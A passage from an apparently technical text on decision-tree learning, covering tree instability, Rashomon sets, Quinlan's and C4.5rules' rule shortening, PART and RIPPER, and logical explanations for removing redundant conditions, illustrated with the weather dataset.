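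Removing case 14 can have a larger effect. "Cool?" and "windy?" then have equal gains on the mornings without sun. If the program breaks the tie by choosing "cool?", the finished tree predicts "play" for rainy, windy mornings that are mild or hot, which reverses four of the 36 predictions.

### Instability in larger datasets

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) distinguishes semantic stability, the degree to which trees make the same predictions, from structural stability, the degree to which they have the same form. The paper measures the structural distance between two trees by finding the best match between their paths.

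The difference matters to people who read the rules. *Technical Note*, a paper on the stability of learning algorithms, describes engineers who used trees to predict low yield in a factory. New batches of data from the same process gave radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them even when their accuracy was demonstrably high. The paper nevertheless defines stability by agreement in predictions, on the grounds that comparisons of form depend too much on how a program writes its results. By that definition, the two weather trees above are perfectly stable.

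Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, measures how far the predicted probability for the same person varies between trees, and splits the variance into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p(x)) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_L(1-p_L)}{n_L}\right]}_{\text{within leaves}} + \underbrace{R^{\text{struct}}(x)}_{\text{between structures}}.$$

Here $p_L$ is the true share of positive cases in the leaf that $x$ reaches, and $n_L$ is the number of training cases there. The first part is the ordinary sampling error of a proportion. The second arises because a different sample produces different tests. To check the formula, Cavus estimated a probability for each case with logistic regression, drew 200 new sets of outcomes from those probabilities and grew trees from each. The sum of the two parts closely matched the variance in the simulation. The average sizes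 were:

| Dataset | Within leaves | Between structures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card clients, Taiwan | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 |
| Home equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 |

For the home equity loans, a variance of 0.0105 corresponds to a typical shift of about ten percentage points in an applicant's predicted probability. However, the ratios may exaggerate the contrast, because in practice Cavus replaces $p_L$ with the observed share, which makes the first part zero in a pure leaf, even if the leaf contains only one case. The measure also doesn't capture changes in conditions that leave the predictions unchanged, like the one after the removal of case 3.

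More data should make the conditions more stable. Anyone who fits a tree to another model's predictions can generate as many cases as they like, and *Approximation Trees* (2018) does so until one test is clearly better than the alternatives. Up to 500,000 generated cases were enough for stable results on most of the paper's datasets.

### The Rashomon set

A program that sees one fixed table still has to choose among trees that fit it about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, score a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for size:

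$$\text{Obj}(t) = \frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{leaves}.$$

The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the best score. For the weather table with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best score is 0.05, from a tree with five leaves and no errors, so the limit is 0.055. Ten trees built from the eight yes/no tests score within this limit. Two begin with "overcast?", four with "sunny?" and four with "rain?". All ten make the same predictions for all 36 mornings. The greedy tree also makes these predictions, but its seven leaves give it a score of 0.07, so it is outside the set.

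Checking every possible tree to find such a set is impractical for real data. With ten yes/no features, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees of depth four or less. TreeFARMS, the program of Xin and colleagues, first finds the best score and uses it to set the limit. It then builds trees piece by piece, scoring each partial tree as if every unfinished part will be perfect. If that score exceeds the limit, the program drops the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. For example, a leaf that predicts "don't play" for all sunny mornings gets cases 9 and 11 wrong. These errors alone add 2/14 = 0.143 to the score, so no tree in the set can contain this leaf. The program also saves work by solving each group of cases only once, even if several routes lead to it.

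The size of the set varies enormously. TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds on Monk2, a standard test problem with 169 cases. It found only one on voting records from the US Congress, even with a tolerance of 15 percent. Xin and colleagues also spent the same length of time growing trees from many subsets of the data, but recovered only a very small part of the set. Resampling is therefore a poor way to judge how many good alternatives exist.

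The two kinds of instability are connected all the same. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes $k$ of $n$ cases, the best tree for the remaining cases lies in the original Rashomon set whenever

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2k}{n \times \text{best score}}.$$

For one morning out of 14, this requires an $\varepsilon$ of 2.86, which allows trees with almost four times the best score. For ten cases out of 10,000 and a best score of 0.2, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is enough. The theorem covers optimal trees, and a greedy program may return a tree that is not optimal.

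Later programs have extended the method to larger tables. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents SORTeD, which lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop early. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, which evaluates each possible split by quickly building a good tree on either side of it, and discards the split if the combined score is too high. This can lose some members of the set, but wherever the exact set was available for comparison, PRAXIS recovered at least 98 percent of it on average. On one dataset with 472 yes/no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, compared with 34 hours for SORTeD.

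### How much the trees in a set differ

Xin and colleagues expected most good trees for Monk2 to share a root, since the first test usually carries the most information. They found many different roots, though two features were especially common. They also computed the lowest and highest importance of each feature across all near-optimal trees. On a dataset about bar coupons, two features that record how often a person visits bars dominated in every good tree. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting rearrest, features that count prior offences were very important in some good trees, but their importance varied widely.

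Part of this variety is only apparent. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, reduced each near-optimal tree to a minimal logical formula, which is the same for any two trees that always agree. They limited the trees to a depth of three and averaged the counts over five subsets of each dataset:

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Distinct formulas |
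|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Trees with the same formula can still differ in which features appear important. If the outcome is positive only when two independent coin flips both come up heads, a tree can test either coin first. By a common measure of importance, the sum of a feature's Gini gains, the coin tested second is twice as important as the one tested first. Duplicates also distort averages over the whole set of trees. In a simulation by McTavish and colleagues with known importances, keeping one tree per formula brought the estimates closer to the true values by a little over a fifth.

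It's less clear how much such averages depend on having the complete set. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) reports that an approximate program, RESPLIT, gave almost the same importances as TreeFARMS. But Heile and colleagues found that on two of the larger datasets they tried, none of RESPLIT's trees belonged to the Rashomon set.

### Reading a condition as the reason

Two small models of the weather table each get 12 of the 14 mornings right. One never uses wind and predicts "play" unless the morning is sunny and humid. The other never uses humidity and predicts "don't play" if it is sunny, or if it is rainy and windy. Someone who sees only one of these models has no good grounds for saying whether wind or humidity matters for play. Calling a feature indispensable is a claim about all the good trees, as with the visits to bars. Some methods try to build a check across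 trees into the rules themselves. SIRUS, for example, keeps only rules that recur across many trees.

A defender of single trees can reply that these alternatives don't matter once a tree is in use. If the insurer's software runs the mined guard, that guard is why a claim of 540 on a normal policy gets the simpler check, even if a million other guards fit the log equally well. The condition is exactly the rule the software applies, so an employee who wants to know why the claim took this route needs only that condition.

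The reply is correct, but it doesn't help an auditor who asks why claims of 540 should get the simpler check. The only reason is that the program set the cutoff midway between two claim amounts in the log.

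## Shortening rules by statistical test and combining them into a classifier

CTree makes no split in the weather table because no test passes its significance check. Quinlan's 1987 procedure applies a similar check after the tree is complete. It writes out the path rules, tests each condition for evidence that it affects the class, and deletes conditions with too little evidence as statistically irrelevant. Unlike purely logical deletions, these deletions can change predictions.

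In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) aimed to make trees readable because he doubted that a structure too complex for experts to follow counts as knowledge, however well it works.

### One condition at a time

To test a condition X, the program takes all training cases that meet the rule's other conditions and sorts them into a two-by-two table:

| | In the class the rule predicts | In another class |
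|---|---|---|
| Meets X | $a$ | $b$ |
| Does not meet X | $c$ | $d$ |

The top row contains the cases that the rule covers. Rule reliability, the share of them that belong to the predicted class, is $a/(a+b)$. This is a flattering figure for a rule that covers very few cases, so Quinlan subtracts half a case from the numerator and calls the result the certainty factor:

$$\text{CF} = \frac{a - \tfrac12}{a+b}.$$

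A rule that is right on every case it covers gets 0.5 if it covers one case, 0.75 if it covers two, and 0.995 if it covers 100.

If the certainty factor is at least as high without X, the condition isn't helping and can go. Otherwise, the program uses Fisher's exact test to find out whether the apparent help could be luck. The test keeps the row and column totals fixed and assumes that X has nothing to do with the class. It then calculates how often chance alone would put at least $a$ cases of the predicted class in the top row:

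$$p = \sum_{i \ge a} \frac{\binom{a+c}{i}\binom{b+d}{a+b-i}}{\binom{a+b+c+d}{a+b}}.$$

Condition X stays in the rule only if $p$ is at most 0.01. When several conditions fail this test, the program deletes the least relevant one, recalculates the tables and repeats the process. It must recalculate because each deletion lets more cases satisfy the rule, so a condition that looked irrelevant may become relevant, or a relevant one may become irrelevant.

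Course notes from UC Davis recommend Fisher's test when the counts expected by chance are below 5. For larger counts they use the chi-square test, which is an approximation, with a correction if the expected counts are between 5 and 10.

### A weather rule that loses all its conditions

Rule 5 of the weather tree is "if not overcast, humidity normal and calm, then play". It covers three mornings, all good for play. The table shows every test the procedure makes on the rule.

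| Conditions in the rule | Condition tested | Meets it (play / don't) | Does not (play / don't) | One-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | not overcast | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1.00 |
| all three | calm | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.40 |
| all three | humidity normal | 3 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 0.20 |
| humidity normal, calm | calm | 4 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 0.43 |
| humidity normal, calm | humidity normal | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0.21 |
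| humidity normal | humidity normal | 6 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 0.13 |

"Not overcast" is dropped first. All four calm mornings with normal humidity suited play, including the overcast one, so the condition makes no difference. "Calm" is then tested on the seven mornings with normal humidity, only one of which was unsuitable. Three of the seven were windy, including the unsuitable one, so the probability that it would be windy by chance alone is 3/7, or 0.43. "Calm" is therefore dropped too. The corresponding probability for humidity, tested on the full table, is lower at 0.13, but still far above 0.01.

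The rule now has no conditions, so it would predict "play" every morning. A program would do the same without any rule, so the rule is dropped. The other six path rules lose all their conditions in the same way, even though the tree they came from classifies all 14 mornings correctly.

With so few cases, even a condition that separates the classes perfectly can fail the test. Humidity divides the five sunny mornings without error into three unsuitable and two suitable. There are ten ways to choose two mornings from five, so chance would produce this separation one time in ten. Eight cases, divided four and four, give at best $p = 1/70$, or 0.014, so at least nine cases must meet a rule's other conditions before any condition can pass at the 1 percent level.

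Whether a condition counts as "statistically irrelevant" therefore depends on the size of the table as well as on the weather. If the table had 70 mornings in the same proportions as the 14, "calm" would have a $p$ of 0.009 among the mornings with normal humidity, and the humidity condition would easily pass the test. The shortened rule would be "if humidity normal and calm, then play". "Not overcast" would still be dropped, because its $p$ remains 1 however often the same pattern repeats.

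There is also a bias in the other direction. Frank (2000), in *Pruning Decision Trees and Lists*, explains that a finite random sample always contains some chance patterns, and a learning program will build them into its model unless something prevents it. The tree learner chose each condition because it separated these same cases well. If eight tests are unrelated to the class and each has a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be close to 8 percent. A $p$ of 0.01 for the selected condition is thus weaker evidence than it would be for a condition chosen in advance. The strict 1 percent level partly compensates for this, but it also deletes real effects in small tables.

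### From separate rules to a classifier

After the rules are shortened, some cases may satisfy several rules and others none. When several rules apply, Quinlan's classifier uses the one with the highest certainty factor. When none applies, a default rule predicts the most common class in the training data.

The program then looks for whole rules to remove. A rule's advantage is the number of extra training errors the classifier would make without it. If any rules have an advantage of zero or less, the program removes the one with the lowest advantage and recalculates the advantages of the rest, since another rule may now be the only one that covers certain cases.

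According to Quinlan, rules also make it possible to combine different trees for the same task. There is no obvious way to merge two trees with different roots, but their rules can be pooled, and the program can remove the superfluous ones as before.

Quinlan found that the final rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on unseen cases. Rules that correct some of the tree's errors predict something different in those cases, so they no longer describe the tree exactly. One reason they can be more accurate is that a tree can't always express a set of alternatives concisely, so it often has to repeat the same tests in different places. Frank and Witten call this the "replicated subtree" problem in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization*. The weather tree tests wind in two places, and its evidence about rain with wind is split between rules 3 and 7, which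 rest on one morning each. If both rules lose their humidity condition, they become the same rule, supported by two mornings.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Genetic and Decision-Tree Classifiers*, Quinlan (1988) found that converting trees to rules gave a significant gain on a small artificial task that is awkward for trees. The task came from work on Boole, a genetic learning system.

### What C4.5rules changed

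C4.5rules, the rule generator that accompanies C4.5, keeps the general plan but replaces most of its parts. It starts from the unpruned tree. Fisher's test is optional and off by default, according to the manual page *c4.5rules* in the C4.5 documentation. The page wrongly describes the test's result as the probability that a condition is irrelevant. The result is the probability of getting data at least this favourable to the condition if the condition is irrelevant.

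Instead of testing significance, the program deletes conditions to lower a pessimistic estimate of the rule's error rate. The estimate is higher than the observed rate, and the gap is widest for rules that cover few cases. *A guide to the verbose output of the C4.5 production rule generator*, from the C4.5 documentation, gives the formula

$$\text{estimated error} = \frac{\text{misses} + 1}{\text{misses} + \text{hits} + 2},$$

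where hits and misses are the training cases that the rule gets right and wrong. The manual page instead refers to a confidence level, 25 percent by default. In that version, the estimate is the error rate at which a rule would do as well as it did, or better, only a quarter of the time. For two hits and no misses, the formula gives 0.25 and the confidence level gives 0.5.

Unlike the 1987 test, the later method can keep a condition that isn't significant at the 1 percent level. Take rule 6, "if not overcast, humidity normal, windy and sunny, then play", which covers only case 11 and has an estimated error of 1/3. Without "windy", it covers two mornings, both suitable, and the estimate falls to 0.25. "Not overcast" can also be removed, because "sunny" already implies it. Without "sunny", the rule covers all seven mornings with normal humidity and gets one wrong, but the estimate still falls,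 to 2/9 or 0.222. Removing the humidity condition as well would raise the estimate to 0.375, so that condition is kept.

The table gives the results for all seven path rules. The tie in rule 3 is broken in favour of deleting humidity. "Rain" stands for the two conditions "not overcast" and "not sunny".

| Path rule | After shortening | Right on | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overcast: play | 4 of 4 | 0.167 |
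| 2 | sunny, humidity high: don't play | 3 of 3 | 0.200 |
| 3 and 7 | rain, windy: don't play | 2 of 2 | 0.250 |
| 4 | not sunny, calm: play | 5 of 5 | 0.143 |
| 5 | humidity normal, calm: play | 4 of 4 | 0.167 |
| 6 | humidity normal: play | 6 of 7 | 0.222 |

The version with the 25 percent confidence level leads to the same six rules. (The guide adds a condition about information gain, which the table ignores.) So the same 14 mornings support six short rules by one standard and none by the other. Neither result is a mistake, because Fisher's test at 1 percent guards against conditions that only seem to matter, whereas the pessimistic estimate keeps a condition if the rule seems likely to do better with it.

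### When shortened rules disagree

Shortened path rules may no longer be mutually exclusive. Only the last "sunny?" test separated rules 6 and 7. Now that rule 6 has lost its "sunny" condition, both rules can match the same case.

Case 6, a rainy, windy morning with normal humidity, was unsuitable for play. It meets the conditions of both "humidity normal: play" and "rain, windy: don't play", so the classifier needs a way to choose between them. The choice determines the prediction for all three possible mornings of this kind, which differ only in temperature. Most overlaps are harmless because the rules agree. Case 13, for example, falls under four of the six rules, and all four predict "play".

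| Basis for the choice | Humidity normal: play | Rain, windy: don't play | Prediction for case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reliability | 0.857 | 1.000 | don't play |
| Certainty factor | 0.786 | 0.750 | play |
| Estimated error (lower wins) | 0.222 | 0.250 | play |
| Fisher's $p$ for the whole rule (lower wins) | 0.133 | 0.110 | don't play |
| Number of conditions (more wins) | 1 | 3 | don't play |
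| False positives of the class (fewer wins) | 1 | 0 | don't play |

Raw reliability gives the right answer here, but the certainty factor does not. Subtracting half a case lowers the score of a rule that covers two mornings by 0.25, but lowers the score of a rule that covers seven by only 0.07. This discount is sensible in general, because two successes out of two are weak evidence. Without it, a program would give great weight to rules that rest on a single lucky case.

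Applying Fisher's test to a whole rule is another way to take the number of cases into account. In a table of 1,000 cases, half of them in each class, a rule that gets three out of three right has a $p$ of 0.125. A rule that gets 100 out of 101 right has a $p$ of less than one in a billion billion, although its reliability is slightly lower. In the weather table, the two values are so close that they give little reason to choose either prediction.

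All the measures of reliability average over every case a rule covers, so a rule can score well and still be wrong for a particular kind of case. "Humidity normal: play" has a good record because it is right on sunny, overcast and calm mornings, but it is wrong on case 6, the only morning in the table that is rainy and windy with normal humidity. Preferring the rule with more conditions avoids this problem, but it also favours rules that have kept conditions by accident.

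C4.5rules ranks classes instead of individual rules. It starts with the class whose rules cover the fewest training cases from other classes (false positives). Within a class, rules with the greatest advantage come first. Here "don't play" would go first, and case 6 would get the right prediction. This order is also easier to follow than a ranking by certainty factor, because all the rules for one class are grouped together.

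Rules often conflict on real data. In *Relevance-Aware Rule*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) shortened rules by Quinlan's 1987 method but left out the step that removes whole rules. On average, more than half of the test cases matched rules for different classes.

### Choosing a subset and a default

Removing whole rules settles the conflict over case 6. If Quinlan's 1987 classifier uses the six short rules, with "play" as the default, it makes one error, on case 6. Without the rule "humidity normal: play", it makes none, because "don't play" now wins for case 6. Case 11 no longer matches any rule, but it still gets "play" by default. The rule therefore has an advantage of −1 and is removed first. The other three rules for "play" then have an advantage of zero, because the default gives the same prediction, so they are removed too. The two remaining rules, both for "don't play", form with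 the default the three-line decision list that makes the same predictions as the weather tree.

C4.5rules selects rules for each class separately. According to the guide in the C4.5 documentation, the program starts with an empty set and adds rules that reduce the number of misclassified cases, beginning with those that have the fewest counterexamples. It removes an added rule if doing so doesn't increase the number of misclassified cases. For "play", it takes the three rules without counterexamples. Adding "Humidity normal: play" would then correct case 11 but misclassify case 6, so the program leaves it out.

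After this selection, the program sets the default to the most common class among the cases that no rule covers. Only case 11 is uncovered, so the default is "play". The result is five rules and a default, again with the same predictions as the tree. This way of choosing the default would matter more if the set contained only the three rules for "play". Six mornings would then be uncovered, five of them labeled "don't play". C4.5rules would choose "don't play" as the default and make one error, while using "play", the most common class in the whole table, would cause five.

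The default also affects how much of the classifier a person can read. In the two-rule version, every "play" comes from the default, which has no conditions, so the only explanation for those nine of the 14 mornings is that neither of the other rules applied. The five-rule version is longer, but it gives a positive reason for eight of the nine.

According to Frank and Witten, C4.5rules chooses the subset of rules for each class by description length, the criterion that Quinlan and Rivest apply to whole trees. Quinlan (1994), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories*, reports that one common way of doing this can select rules that predict poorly, and that adding a simple bias helps. Quinlan (1995), in *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, replaced this bias with a new encoding scheme, which gave a small but useful gain in accuracy on 25 datasets. The choice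 of rules therefore depends partly on the encoding scheme, which isn't visible in the finished rules.

### Building the list one rule at a time

Frank and Witten count five separate stages in C4.5rules and object to its complexity. On noisy data, its running time can grow with the cube of the number of cases, so a table ten times as long may take a thousand times as long to process. They also point out that, however many tests are deleted, each rule is still limited to tests from a single path of the original tree.

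Cendrowska (1987) raised a more radical objection in the same year as Quinlan's procedure. She argued that expert systems built on ID3's trees often require irrelevant information because of the way the trees are grown. The weather tree, for example, needs the humidity even on a rainy morning. Her program PRISM therefore induces separate rules directly instead of repairing rules taken from a tree.

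Many later programs do this by "separate and conquer". They learn one rule, set aside the cases it covers and learn the next rule from the rest. The best known is RIPPER, which shortens each rule as soon as it is complete and revises the whole set at the end. Frank and Witten show how early shortening can go wrong, in what they call "hasty generalization". In their example, the true pattern consists of three rules, two for a positive class and one for a negative class. The program checks its deletions on 110 cases held back for the purpose:

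| Rule | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| if a, then positive | 30 | 5 |
| if not a, and b, then positive | 66 | 6 |
| if neither a nor b, then negative | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the program has just learned the first rule, which is wrong on 5 of 35 cases, or 14.3 percent. Without its only condition, the rule would call every case positive and be wrong on 14 of 110, or 12.7 percent. The program therefore deletes the condition. The rule now covers every case, so the program never learns the other two rules, although all three together would have made only 11 errors. This happens because the program deletes the condition before looking for patterns in the remaining cases.

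Frank and Witten's own program, PART, avoids this by growing only part of a tree for each rule. It chooses a test as C4.5 would and expands the purest group first. Once all the branches below a node have ended in leaves, PART replaces the node with a single leaf if that doesn't raise the estimated error. It therefore removes a condition only after exploring everything below it. The first time it keeps a node instead of replacing it, it stops growing the tree and leaves the other branches unexplored. It then turns the leaf with the most cases into a rule, discards the tree and starts again with the cases that the rule doesn't cover.

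On the weather table, with C4.5's usual settings, PART first splits by outlook. The overcast group is pure. The program then expands one other group, say the sunny mornings, finds that humidity separates them perfectly and stops. The largest leaf is "overcast", with four mornings, so this becomes the first rule. Among the remaining ten mornings humidity is the best test. Each half ends as a single leaf that is right on four of five mornings, because the estimates don't support further splits in such small groups. The finished list is short:

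```
if overcast:             play
else if humidity high:   don't play
else:                    play
```

The list gets cases 4 and 6 wrong and differs from the weather tree on six of the 36 possible mornings, all of them rainy. It no longer uses wind. The list never gives conflicting answers, because the first rule that applies decides. But the rule "humidity high: don't play" is reliable only in its place in the list. If it stood first, it would also get cases 3 and 12 wrong, which were overcast, humid and good for play.

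Frank and Witten compared PART with three other programs on 34 standard datasets. C5.0 is the commercial successor of C4.5.

| PART compared with | Datasets where PART was significantly better | Significantly worse | Probability of so uneven a score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 9 | 6 | 0.30 |
| C5.0 | 6 | 10 | 0.23 |
| RIPPER | 14 | 6 | 0.06 |

They conclude that PART is about as accurate as C4.5 and probably more accurate than RIPPER, and present simplicity as its main advantage. This seems fair. The individual results are, if anything, less certain than "significantly" suggests, because each rests on ten rounds of testing that reuse the same cases. PART produced fewer rules than C4.5 and C5.0 on 18 datasets and more on 16. RIPPER's rule sets were always smaller than PART's, so on the 14 datasets where PART was more accurate, a user must weigh accuracy against length.

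Other researchers have tried leaving the rules unordered. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026) describes decision sets, collections of if-then rules that each apply independently, as simpler and easier to interpret than decision lists. That is true as long as overlapping rules agree. On a rainy, windy morning, the rule "if humidity is normal, play" can't be interpreted alone, because its prediction stands only if it overrides a conflicting rule that the reader may not have seen.

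## Removing conditions without changing any prediction

A stricter way of shortening path rules than Quinlan's deletes a condition only if it is redundant, meaning that the tree still makes the same prediction for every case the shorter rule covers. The shortened rules therefore never conflict. The check uses only the tree, so the number of training cases, which strongly affects Quinlan's significance test, doesn't affect the result.

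### Why paths collect redundant conditions

A learning program chooses each test to separate the classes among all the cases at a node. The rule for every leaf below that node then includes a condition from the test, whether or not it matters for that leaf. The weather tree's rules for rainy mornings include an unnecessary humidity condition because humidity best separates the classes across all ten mornings without an overcast sky.

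Hong and colleagues connect this to a simple property of averages. The share of a class at a node is the weighted average of its shares in the two branches:

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 .$$

If a test raises the share of a class in one branch, it must lower it in the other. Half of the ten mornings without overcast suited play. Splitting them by humidity raises that share to 4/5 in the normal-humidity branch and lowers it to 1/5 in the high-humidity branch. Rule 7 predicts "don't play", but one of its conditions is normal humidity, and unsuitable mornings are rarer in that branch. Hong and colleagues call such a condition mismatched because it lowers the share of the class that the rule predicts.

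A mismatched condition is suspicious, but it may still be necessary. Deciding that requires an exact definition of what a prediction needs.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Izza and colleagues work with two kinds of explanation. Suppose a model $\kappa$ predicts class $c$ for a case with the feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$. A set $X$ of features is sufficient, as before, if fixing their values guarantees this prediction:

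$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c .$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It explains why the model predicted $c$.

A contrastive explanation answers the question of why the model didn't predict something else. It is a minimal set $Y$ of features whose release allows another prediction, while all other features keep their values:

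$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c .$$

Case 13, the overcast, calm morning with normal humidity, has two abductive explanations: its outlook alone, and its humidity and wind together. No single change alters the prediction "play", but the tree predicts "don't play" for a sunny, humid morning and for a rainy, windy one. The contrastive explanations are therefore {outlook, humidity} and {outlook, wind}. When a contrastive explanation contains only one feature, changing that feature alone can change the prediction, as with a pivotal test.

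Each kind of explanation determines the other, because the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set of several sets shares at least one member with each of them. In the example, outlook alone hits both {outlook, humidity} and {outlook, wind}. Without outlook, both humidity and wind are needed.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, one could hold the set fixed, change the features in that explanation and get a different prediction, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, the features outside it don't include a complete one. No change to those outside features can alter the prediction, so the set is sufficient.

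To shorten rules, Izza and colleagues adapt both definitions to paths. A path explanation uses only features that the path tests, and it keeps the conditions as the tree states them. For a morning with a humidity of 85 in the numeric golf table, it would contain "humidity above 75", which is more informative than "humidity is 85" because it also covers other mornings. Using only the path's features also excludes some valid explanations. The path of case 13 tests only whether it is overcast, so humidity and wind don't count as a path explanation.

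### Checking a path

A path rule guarantees its prediction because it conflicts with every path that leads to a different prediction. A condition is redundant if the rule still conflicts with all those paths without it. The table shows this for rule 3, "if not overcast, humidity high, not sunny and windy, then don't play". The table treats each yes/no test as a separate feature.

| Path to "play" | Conditions of rule 3 that conflict with it |
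|---|---|
| 1: overcast | not overcast |
| 4: not overcast, humidity high, not sunny, calm | windy |
| 5: not overcast, humidity normal, calm | humidity high; windy |
| 6: not overcast, humidity normal, windy, sunny | humidity high; not sunny |

The shortened rule must keep at least one condition from each row. "Not overcast" and "windy" must stay, since each is the only entry in its row. "Windy" is also in the row for path 5. For path 6, either "humidity high" or "not sunny" is enough. Either of these two can therefore be removed, but not both, so the rule has two irreducible versions.

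Removing every row that contains another complete row leaves exactly the contrastive explanations of the path. A tree has at most one contrastive explanation for each path with a different prediction, so a program can list them all quickly. There can be exponentially many abductive explanations, but finding one is easy.

Izza and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one without writing out every path:

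```
shorten(path):
    free = all features that the path doesn't test
    for each feature f on the path:
        add f to free
        if other_prediction(root, path, free):
            remove f from free
    return the path's conditions on features not in free

other_prediction(node, path, free):
    if node is a leaf:
        return whether its prediction differs from the path's
    for each branch of node:
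        if the node's feature is in free
           or the branch is compatible with the path:
            if other_prediction(child on that branch, path, free):
                return true
    return false
```

The program removes the conditions on one feature at a time, then searches the tree from the root. At a node that tests a feature with no conditions in the rule, it follows every branch. At other nodes, it follows only branches compatible with the path's conditions. If it finds a leaf with a different prediction, the feature is necessary, and the program puts its conditions back into the rule.

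Rule 6 is "if not overcast, humidity normal, windy and sunny, then play". Removing "not overcast" adds only the overcast leaf, which also predicts "play", so the condition can go. Removing the humidity condition adds the humid, sunny leaf, which predicts "don't play", so that condition stays. The wind condition can go because removing it adds only another "play" leaf. "Sunny" stays because removing it adds the "don't play" leaf of rule 7. The simplified rule is "if humidity normal and sunny, then play".

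The program makes one search per feature on the path, and each search visits a node at most once. The running time for a path is therefore at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, and the bound for a whole tree is this times the number of paths. A tree's paths list every way to reach another prediction, but many other kinds of model have no such list, which makes the same question computationally hard for them.

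The program needs to try each feature only once, because if releasing a feature allows another prediction, it will still do so after more features are released. But the order can change the result, as rule 3 shows, and the result may not be the shortest possible. Starting from all the features of case 13, the program ends with humidity and wind if it releases outlook first, and with outlook alone if it releases humidity first. Finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

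### The sibling-leaf certificate

Hong and colleagues found a simpler way to identify many redundant conditions. If one branch of a test leads directly to a leaf that predicts "play", any rule for "play" on the other branch can drop its condition from that test. In the weather tree, an overcast sky leads directly to "play", so the other rules for "play" don't need the condition "not overcast".

A case that meets all the conditions the rule has kept may also meet all the deleted ones, and then it reaches the rule's own leaf. Otherwise, it leaves the rule's path at the first deleted condition it fails, counting from the root, and the other branch there leads directly to a leaf with the same prediction. The case gets that prediction either way, so the program can delete all such conditions at once.

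The certificate deletes five of the weather tree's 23 conditions, from four rules. The full path check deletes seven, from five rules:

| Path rule | After the sibling-leaf certificate | After the full path check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | overcast: play | same |
| 2 | not overcast, humidity high, sunny: don't play | same |
| 3 | not overcast, humidity high, windy: don't play | same |
| 4 | humidity high, not sunny, calm: play | not sunny, calm: play |
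| 5 | humidity normal, calm: play | same |
| 6 | humidity normal, sunny: play | same |
| 7 | not overcast, humidity normal, windy, not sunny: don't play | not overcast, windy, not sunny: don't play |

The certificate misses the humidity conditions in rules 4 and 7 because neither branch of the humidity test leads directly to a leaf. To find them, a program has to look further down both branches. Hong and colleagues report the same counts for their own weather tree, which also has 23 conditions in seven rules. They don't print that tree, so its details may differ.

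The shortened rules overlap, but they can't make conflicting predictions. For example, a rainy, calm morning with normal humidity meets the conditions of rules 4 and 5, and both predict "play". Every possible morning still satisfies at least one rule, since deleting conditions never makes a rule cover fewer cases. The rules therefore need no ranking and no default prediction. They also require fewer measurements. On a rainy morning, rules 4 and 7 now give a prediction without a humidity reading, which partly addresses Cendrowska's complaint that trees require irrelevant information.

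### Facts about the weather that the tree doesn't contain

Rule 2 keeps "not overcast" beside "sunny", although a sunny morning can't be overcast. The condition stays because the check treats "overcast?" and "sunny?" as independent, so it allows for a morning that is both, and the tree would predict "play" for that morning at the root. The condition becomes redundant only when we add the fact that each morning has one outlook. With this fact, a program can delete eight conditions from six rules. Izza and colleagues also express their check as a set of logical clauses, and a user can add facts of this kind without making the problem much harder.

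Another solution is to treat outlook as one feature with three values, as Izza and colleagues do when they define redundancy. Before checking for redundancy, they combine a path's conditions on the same feature, so "not overcast" and "sunny" become "sunny". The seven paths then contain 18 features, of which five are redundant, one in each of rules 3 to 7. The tree therefore has seven or eight redundant conditions, depending on what one assumes about outlook, or five redundant features.

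The tree that splits outlook into three branches has no redundant conditions. Deleting any condition from one of its five rules would make that rule cover a morning for which the tree predicts the opposite. Without "sunny", for example, the rule "if sunny and humidity high, don't play" would cover humid, overcast mornings, when the tree predicts play. The two trees always make the same predictions, so the redundancy in the yes/no tree's rules comes entirely from that tree's shape.

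### Redundancy in the smallest possible trees

It would be natural to blame redundancy on greedy learning and expect a smallest tree to avoid it. Izza and colleagues prove that this is wrong. Imagine an alarm that should sound if at least one of $m$ sensors is on:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \dots \vee x_m .$$

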